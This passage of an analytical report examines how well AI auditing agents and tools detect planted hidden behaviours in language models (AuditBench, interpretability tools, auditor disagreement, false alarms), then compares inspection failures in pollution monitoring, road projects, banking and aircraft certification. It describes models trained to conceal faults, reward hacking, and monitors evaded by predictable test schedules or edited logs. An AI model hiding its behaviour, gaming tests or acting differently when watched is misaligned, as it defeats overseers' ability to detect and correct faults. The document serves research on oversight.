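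That is a large improvement, but smaller than independent runs would produce. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. Either the copies tended to fixate on the same wrong hypotheses, or the agent that combined the findings sometimes rejected a correct one. The 42% may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game.

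The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance, such as excessive flattery. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This task is much easier than open-ended investigation because the researcher has already supplied the hypothesis.

The third agent looks for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced and decide which ones mattered. The agent therefore saved people from devising and holding the conversations, but judging the results was the harder part for the human auditors in the Redwood study.

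### AuditBench

Testing auditing methods on a single model with a planted behaviour cannot show which methods work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers trained in each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models.

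The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that the auditor keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it has to narrow its suspicions to ten guesses, and another AI model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools and ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set, or 896 runs per set.

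| What the agent could use, besides ordinary conversation | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper model that had the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that started many of the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
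| Reports from Petri, an existing auditing tool | 30.9% |

A run counts as successful in these percentages if one guess in ten is right, so an inspector who received the list would usually also have to rule out several wrong guesses. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised their scores slightly.

The three techniques in the table were almost useless until a helper model applied them on a large scale. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it without the helper. When the agent could start the target's answers, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence when researchers test it alone but does not help the agent that has it.

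Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to follow up possible faults suggested there, such as a drive for self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. The reports helped with some faults. In 41 of 64 runs with the reports, the agent identified the models that give in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. But on the models that withhold information out of concern for animals, the reports reduced its successes from 60 to 37. An inspectorate could run some agents with the reports and some without to get the benefit of both.

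In other runs, the agent had good evidence but did not understand what it meant. One model with a planted behavior becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this directly, but agents interpreted it as flattery and guessed wrong. The agent can check a hypothesis fairly easily, but finding the right one among a vast number of possibilities is hard. A list of ten guesses is therefore useful to an inspector, who only has to check them.

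How the researchers trained the targets made as much difference as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admission. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool raised the default score on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. A developer who reported only the result from the easiest group would give a regulator too much confidence in the method. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a fault that researchers didn't train into it.

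### Looking inside the model

Tools that read a model's internal activations appeal to auditors because a model that gives misleading answers still has to compute them. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into many "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. In the human auditing game, the fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one connected with reward-model errors.

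At first the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But when they used the same sentence to search the training data by similarity of meaning, they found the crucial documents equally well. The two methods gave different results for one of the model's omelette recipes, which included chocolate. A search based on the recipe returned only other recipes, while the features active as the model wrote it included ones about reward-model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that it could not tell from the experiment whether interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computation means, helps in a practical audit.

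AuditBench included five tools of this kind, and their effect depended on the target. On the easiest group of models, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the weaker training against admission, they made almost no difference. On both groups with the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. The worst tool shifted the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty. Targets then confessed to faults they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its overall success fell to 22.3%.

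In a few cases the tools made a large difference. One model in the easy group is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation comes up. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Two of the tools that used a helper model did slightly better, with 15 each, without needing access to the activations.

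Part of the difficulty is that internal records can also contain too much to read. Anthropic's interpretability researchers say that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which reflect syntax or other things of no interest to an auditor. The researchers have tried averaging activations over each turn of a conversation to reduce the number.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which is to retrain a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even without the context that normally triggers them. That would help with models that misbehave only in response to a code word, which sampling is very unlikely to catch. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other auditing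 tools.

### Would a different auditor catch what one auditor missed?

The nine models in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent judges, but they were comparing pairs of sentences rather than auditing. There is less evidence from actual audits, and it suggests larger differences between auditors.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario to tempt the target into misbehaving and other models judge the transcript. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One behaviour tested was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok was the auditor, but both scored close to the minimum when GPT-5.6 Sol was.

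An inspector who used only GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have seen hardly any reward hacking, even though the same models readily did it when another auditor tested them. This supports using auditors from different model families. The results also give no sign that Grok was lenient when auditing another copy of itself, but one behaviour is not enough to rule that out.

However, the auditor's instructions mattered as much as its family. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the scores fell from 4.8 and 3.9 to 1.3 and 1.8. When they gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the related test, without any records, produced most of that rise. With a different description of the same behaviour, the effect disappeared.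 Two auditors can thus disagree because of different weaknesses or different set-ups, and a single reported rate of misbehaviour means little without a description of the set-up.

Safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from many of the audits that tested whether a target would follow harmful instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused so many judging tasks that the researchers replaced it with a panel of three open models from different families. The panel's agreement was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This score counts agreement whether the judges were right or wrong, so it does not measure how often all three were wrong together.

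The study also did not measure whether auditors' errors become more alike as models improve. There is reason to expect this, because shared weaknesses may remain as individual ones shrink. Suppose a shared weakness hides 2% of faults from two auditors, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.07, and adding the second auditor cuts the share of missed faults from 21.6% to 5.9%. If both improve until they independently miss only 2% of the rest, while the shared weakness remains, the correlation rises to about 0.5. The pair misses fewer faults than before, but the second auditor adds less, cutting the share missed only from 4.0% to 2.0%. The correlation would not rise this way if progress removed shared weaknesses as quickly as individual ones, so developers would need to measure the overlap again for each generation of models.

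### Auditors that reject sound work

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included sound models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal the sabotage, which made them easier to catch. By the formula for a clean sample, zero false alarms on two sound models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

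In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on a larger scale. They asked five AI overseers to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as good food at a low price. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied whether each review named its restaurant and how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its work. Every overseer judged each recommendation at four levels of detail, from no description to eight steps of claimed checking. In the most detailed version, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

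The researchers expected that a confident description of careful work might fool the overseers, but across 4,551 judgements the overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the description. More detailed descriptions did increase false alarms, in which an overseer rejects a correct recommendation. The most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no description and 96% with a detailed one. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a false alarm by about 44%, which would raise a false-alarm rate of 10% to about 14%.

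Many of these rejections happened because the reviews did not always say which restaurant they described. In about 60% of the false alarms in those cases, the overseer said it could not connect a review to a restaurant. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and many of the false alarms, but susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the description grew longer. They seem to have treated claims they could not confirm as false.

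The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models from different companies, while two Anthropic models barely changed. This is some evidence that an auditor from another model family makes different errors, but with only five models, the difference could just as easily be due to general ability. The study also did not test well-hidden faults, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible.

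For the laboratory with 10,000 pieces of research, the size of these rates matters more than their cause. If 100 pieces are faulty, an overseer that catches all of them but rejects 96% of sound work would send the inspector 9,604 pieces, which would save almost no reading. Recording more of what a system does also does not always help. More detailed accounts made some overseers less useful, so a record needs to link each claim to the evidence for it. In the Magentic-UI study, an agent's account of its own work seemed to make people overconfident when they accepted wrong answers. In this experiment, a similar account made some AI overseers reject right answers, so the same record may have opposite effects on human and AI reviewers.

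### What practitioners ask of auditing agents

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested what to try, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions also steered what people tried next, and many accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change.

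The researchers then showed the results to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. In addition to a summary of the failures, the practitioners wanted to know which kinds of misuse the audit had covered and left out, how the agents had arrived at each finding, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after the developer had tried to fix the problem. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that somebody has to maintain and evaluate. Four practitioners are a small sample, but their requests are consistent with the other experiments. In the study by Slater and colleagues, scores moved by several points when the auditor received different background material, so a reader could not interpret a score without knowing what the auditor had been given.

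### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers usually evaluate an auditing agent by planting faults for it to find, so the results are useful only to the extent that planted faults resemble natural ones. Planted faults may be easier to find, because the auditor knows there is something to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite research showing that narrow extra training changes a small part of a model in ways that tools can read. A fault that develops over the whole of training may leave no such concentrated trace.

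Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their targets not to admit to the planted behaviour, while many natural faults involve no concealment. The marking can also understate the agent's performance. Llama 3.3 has quirks of its own, and an agent that reports one of these gets no credit because the researchers did not plant it.

Auditing agents have found behaviour in real models that nobody had planted. An Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found behaviours that the company later described in its published assessment of Claude 4. These discoveries show that the agent can find naturally occurring faults, but they don't show what share of such faults it finds.

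Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to get a known answer without planting a behaviour in the model. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out unexpected behaviour, and tests which edits to the prompt make that behaviour more or less common. In one example, a model made a coding error, apparently because the names in the code misled it. If that explanation is right, changing the names should prevent the error, and the researchers can check this by running the edited prompt and counting how often the error occurs.

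The researchers used these measured outcomes to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or from the transcript and one of the tools. All three tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted faults, but none improved the predictions for this natural behaviour. This held across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually described the behaviour and its suspected cause, which were both already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether the suspected cause had actually produced the behaviour.

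The contrast with the earlier games does not prove that planting the faults made the tools look useful, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden fault. Most of the natural behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and such tools might do better on more sophisticated ones. But developers use the same tools to support claims about their own models, for instance that a model regarded its workaround for a restriction as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, say that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence for now. An inspector given such a claim could ask what someone reading only the transcript would have concluded, and whether the developer tested the claim by changing the prompt.

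## Field studies of inspectors, auditors and monitors in other industries

Unlike the people and AI agents in those experiments, working auditors often have a reason to hide a fault they find, because a client who dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year. Economists have studied this and other weaknesses of inspection in factories, road building, air monitoring and banking. In the most informative studies, somebody measured the pollution or spending a second time, so researchers could check the official report against an independent figure.

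### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has relied on delegated testing since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. A team from the firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had seemingly strong safeguards: team members needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification.

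*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audit requirement on the grounds that nobody followed up on the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

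The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
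- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

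Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems. The figures for the new system are approximate because they are sums of estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
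| According to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

These figures also give an upper bound on the auditors' sensitivity. Under the old system, 44.3% of the repeat readings broke the limit, but the auditors reported violations in only 15.5% of theirs. Even if every violation they reported was real, they reported only 35% of all violations. The same calculation for the new system gives at most 86%.

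The dust readings from auditors under the old system were especially suspicious. These auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking implausibly clean. Repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Most of the rest were over the limit, but some were much cleaner than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a passing reading cost less than taking a real one. The new system reduced this bunching, but auditors still put 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

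Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a new-system plant. The improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors, because the same firms reported differently when the incentives changed.

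About six months after the last audits, the new-system plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

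Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not help if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

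Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Since all of these plants got the bonus at the same time, something else could have caused the jump.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effect might have faded after two years, for instance if the engineers doing the repeat checks had started to collude with the auditors.

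### Other ways to influence an auditor

An auditee that cannot choose its monitor may still be able to pay it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities where an assigned private firm runs the air-monitoring stations. The assignment is unrelated to the city's economy or environment. Some cities signed other contracts with their assigned firm, and air pollution figures fell around the time of signing. The reform led to more of these contracts among officials who were still eligible for promotion, but not among those aged 58 or over. An AI developer could also offer consulting work to its assigned evaluator, and a rule about who pays the audit fee would not prevent this.

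Audits of factories that supply global brands form a much larger dataset, though without repeat checks. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether factories followed brands' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between good and bad factories would not affect the results.

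One study of factory audits found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Who paid was not randomly assigned, but the brand nearly always decided, and people the researchers interviewed said that the decision did not depend on the factory's attitude or its record of violations. That makes it less likely that factories paid for their own audits only when they had few violations to hide.

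Teams also reported fewer violations if they had less experience or training, if all their members were men, or if any member had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted the last result, reasoning that returning auditors tend to look for the same things again and may grow friendly with the managers. The factory might instead have fixed its problems since the previous visit, but the analysis controls for the number of earlier audits, which should account for much of that improvement.

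Nobody recounted the violations at these factories, so the researchers cannot say whether a team with fewer findings missed problems or chose not to report them. They cite earlier research in which experienced inspectors deliberately overlooked minor breaches that new inspectors would have recorded. Auditors can also miss serious problems. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

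Rotating auditors brings a fresh view, but a new auditor may need months to understand how an AI laboratory runs its experiments. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments of more than a year might suit them better. Each team could mix old and new auditors, but this may not fully solve the problem, because Short and colleagues found fewer reported violations when even one member was a returning auditor.

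### More inspections or better-chosen ones

Two field experiments on the frequency of inspection had very different results. The first, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into each road, and Olken measured missing spending as the difference between their estimate and the village's official accounts. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

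The size of that increase matters because a much smaller penalty is enough to deter theft when an audit is certain. By the formula for inspection games, auditing 4% of projects deters theft only if the penalty is at least 24 times what the thief gains, even if the auditors never miss anything. When audits are certain, nobody has to decide which projects to audit either.

Olken also tested whether involving more villagers in monitoring would help, and on average it made little difference. It reduced missing wages but, according to *Monitoring Corruption*, had no effect on missing materials, probably because workers know what they were paid but can't easily tell how much stone lies under a finished road. If so, the villagers had the same difficulty as a reviewer who can check the arithmetic in an AI-written paper but not its experimental design.

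Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation did substantially reduce missing money, but only in villages without an audit. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project when they expect an official auditor to do it. Similarly, engineers in a laboratory that introduced an automated auditor might read each other's work less carefully, which would make the net benefit smaller than the auditor's own detection rate suggests.

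In the second experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the same Gujarat regulator as in the trial of pollution auditors. The regulator inspected some plants twice as often and had to choose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The reason seems to be that the regulator's ordinary inspections were far from random. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In a 2014 version of the paper, which used data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, they estimated that an extra inspection imposed about half the usual cost on a plant.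 Random inspections were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, which were the plants the regulator punished.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters. A random inspection has a 5% chance of reaching one. If inspectors' local knowledge raises that chance to 15%, the inspections they choose will find three times as many extreme polluters as the same number of random ones. Local knowledge can therefore be useful even if most of the chosen inspections go to other plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

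Randomly assigning auditors helped in one Gujarat trial because plants had been using their choice of auditor to get favourable reports. In the other trial, inspectors had already been choosing which plants to inspect fairly well, so selecting plants at random did little.

The 2018 result supports spending part of an AI inspector's budget on suspicious cases, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for comprehension audits. How large that part should be depends on whether faulty AI research shows signs as useful as a dirty factory's reputation, and nobody has shown that it does. The result is not a reason to abandon random sampling. The trial measured how much inspections improved compliance, while a random sample can also estimate how common faults are. Random inspections may also be the only way to discover that inspectors' suspicions are misdirected.

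### Monitors that polluters can predict or control

Under the Clean Air Act, many American air-quality monitors take a reading once every six days, on a fixed schedule. One day in six would be a large sample if polluters did not know the schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the same areas, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap came from short reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard.

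Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the gaps were largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining or wood-product manufacturing.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If pollution is 90 on the one monitored day in six and 100 on the other five, the official average will be 90 however long monitoring continues. The true average is just over 98, but only someone who measures on the other days can discover that. An AI model that recognises a test poses the same difficulty for an inspector. The cities had an easier task than a model does, since they needed only a calendar to know when they were being monitored. An inspectorate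 that tests models at fixed times or with a familiar set of questions makes its tests easier to recognise and needlessly gives up some of its advantage.

Gaps in a record may be strategic. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs that someone had shut them down at convenient times, and found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector who receives an AI developer's logs should therefore check when the missing entries occur as well as how many there are. Losing a random 1% of a log would remove little information, but a developer who chose which 1% to delete could remove every failed experiment.

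Automation can remove some opportunities to alter a record. China automated its air monitoring in different cities on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings immediately before and after each change. Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Installing a new monitor would not make the air dirtier, so the sudden jump suggests that pollution had been under-reported before.

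According to the American Economic Association, estimated changes in reported pollution after automation were positive in more than 70% of cities, and 33 of those increases were individually statistically significant, so the manipulation was widespread. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported most. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests that the false readings had led them to take too few precautions.

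Automatic monitoring is less reassuring when the polluter owns the monitor. Chinese coal power plants have instruments in their chimneys that continuously record emissions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these records with satellite data. After stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect in July 2014, the plants' instruments showed a fall of 13.9%, but the fall in the satellite measures was on average only about half as large.

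A satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources, so that difference alone does not prove that plants falsified their data. The variation between plants is more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the two measures matched less closely at the plants where standards had tightened most, which had the strongest reason to report a large reduction.

The Chinese studies suggest that an inspector should ask who controls an instrument before asking how much it records. A developer's log of every action an AI agent takes may still be of limited value if the developer can edit it or decide what counts as an action. The attestation hardware that Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend could make the log harder to edit later, but someone still has to choose what the system records.

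### Banks that estimate their own risks

Bank regulators face a problem similar to an AI inspector's, because they supervise complicated models that they did not build. Regulators require banks to hold capital to absorb losses, with more capital for riskier loans. Under model-based regulation, a bank uses its own statistical model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank, which knows the most about the risk, gains from understating it.

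Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans to study the introduction of model-based capital requirements in Germany. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. The rules were supposed to make capital requirements follow risk more closely, but banks used them to reduce their requirements, and large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

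In a 2016 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Most loans don't default, so this gap is large relative to the default rate. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 loans will default, it prepares for 100 defaults, but with an error of that size there would be 150 to 200.

The researchers could detect the bias without rebuilding the banks' models, because they could wait and count the defaults. For a regulator, the drawback is that by the time enough loans have failed to show that an estimate was wrong, the bank has operated for years with too little capital. The method also works best when failures are common enough to count, so a bank's estimate of the chance of a once-in-a-century crisis is much harder to check.

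The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the new model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but lower risk weights, the figures that determine how much capital a bank needs. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which offered a quicker clue to the extra risk. The banks most likely recognised this risk when they set the interest rates, even though they left it out of their reports to the regulator.

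An inspector of AI systems could look for similar inconsistencies. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its agents rarely exceed their instructions, but requires two employees to approve everything the agents do on its own servers. This might be ordinary caution, but it would give the inspector good reason to ask for the developer's internal error figures. People inside a company usually need accurate information for some purpose, and the inspector can look for the records they use.

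A regulator could also require developers to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then compare the forecasts with what happens after release. The OpenAI researchers made this kind of comparison themselves and found that they had greatly underestimated calculator hacking. They had a plausible technical explanation, and one error, even a large one, does not suggest dishonesty. A developer's errors would look more like those of the German banks if its forecasts were consistently too low, and most so where a higher forecast would have delayed a release.

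### What could an AI inspector measure again?

Most of these studies depend on a second measurement of something physical or financial. The table lists possible equivalents for an audit of AI research.

| Setting | Second measurement | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | A repeat reading at the same place about ten days later | Rerunning a reported experiment with the same code, data and random seeds |
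| Road projects in Indonesia | Engineers' estimates of what went into the road | Comparing the reported experiments with the computing time that the laboratory used |
| Air monitoring in the United States and China | Satellite data | Records of ordinary use that the developer does not control |
| German banks | Later defaults | Counting misbehaviour after release |

Comparing reported experiments with the computing time used might be the easiest check to introduce. If the laboratory's agents report one successful experiment but used enough computing time for fifty, the inspector can ask about the other 49 without understanding the research. This check would not catch a fault inside a single honest-looking run, just as an engineer's estimate of the stone in a road does not show whether the road goes to the right place.

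Rerunning an experiment can confirm that it produces the number in the report, if the laboratory kept the materials needed to repeat it. Deciding whether the number supports the report's conclusion takes judgement, as do many of an AI auditor's decisions. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers who rechecked their work measured the same chemicals with the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their results was good evidence that somebody had misreported. Two auditors of an AI system may disagree only because they set up the test differently, as in the study by Slater and colleagues.

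To recheck AI audits in the same way, a regulator would have to make the first auditor record the whole procedure, including prompts, tools and model versions, so that a second auditor could repeat it. Even then, the second auditor would confirm only that the procedure gives the first auditor's result. If both used a test that the model can distinguish from ordinary use, they would reach the same wrong result.

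The Gujarat reform also involved auditors who could already do the job. Measuring dust in a chimney is routine for a qualified team, so once the incentives changed, the auditors only had to take the readings and report them. The auditors in the Redwood experiment had no client to please and still missed most of the planted faults. A central fund and random assignment would probably not have helped them, because these reforms can only stop auditors from suppressing faults they have noticed.

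Even so, the evidence on payment probably carries over best to AI, because the conflict of interest does not depend on what the auditor measures. An evaluator that wants a developer to hire it again has the same reason to be lenient as an audit firm in Gujarat. Leniency may also be harder to detect if the developer's system is hard to judge, since the evaluator can defend almost any conclusion as a reasonable interpretation. The Gujarat trial does not show how large the effect would be in a market with a few well-known evaluators. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in such a market may care more about their reputations, but add that American experience suggests concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

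A regulator could create a second measurement where none exists. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. They considered repeat checks a good substitute because pollution already varies by chance. A regulator could test AI auditors in a similar way by planting faults, which can also keep reviewers alert, and paying a bonus for each one found. It would also have to include records it has good reason to believe are sound and deduct money for false alarms on them. Otherwise, auditors could earn the full bonus by flagging everything.

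## Three case histories: aircraft certification, diesel emissions and nuclear safeguards

The field studies of pollution and road building worked because somebody took a second measurement. Regulators of aircraft, cars and nuclear material have legal powers, trained staff and decades of practice, yet all three have missed something serious. In each case, official investigators later worked out what the inspectors had measured themselves and what they had accepted from the company or country they were inspecting.

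### How the FAA delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design, but the law lets it delegate much of the work, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who check whether a design meets the rules. The company hires and pays these "authorised representatives", but in this role they are supposed to act for the FAA.

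The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep the new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegating that much was normal for the industry, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

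The FAA has to know which items are new to keep the riskiest ones for its own review. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend the old certificate. A manufacturer in that position can save time and money by presenting a new feature as a small addition to an old one.

### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

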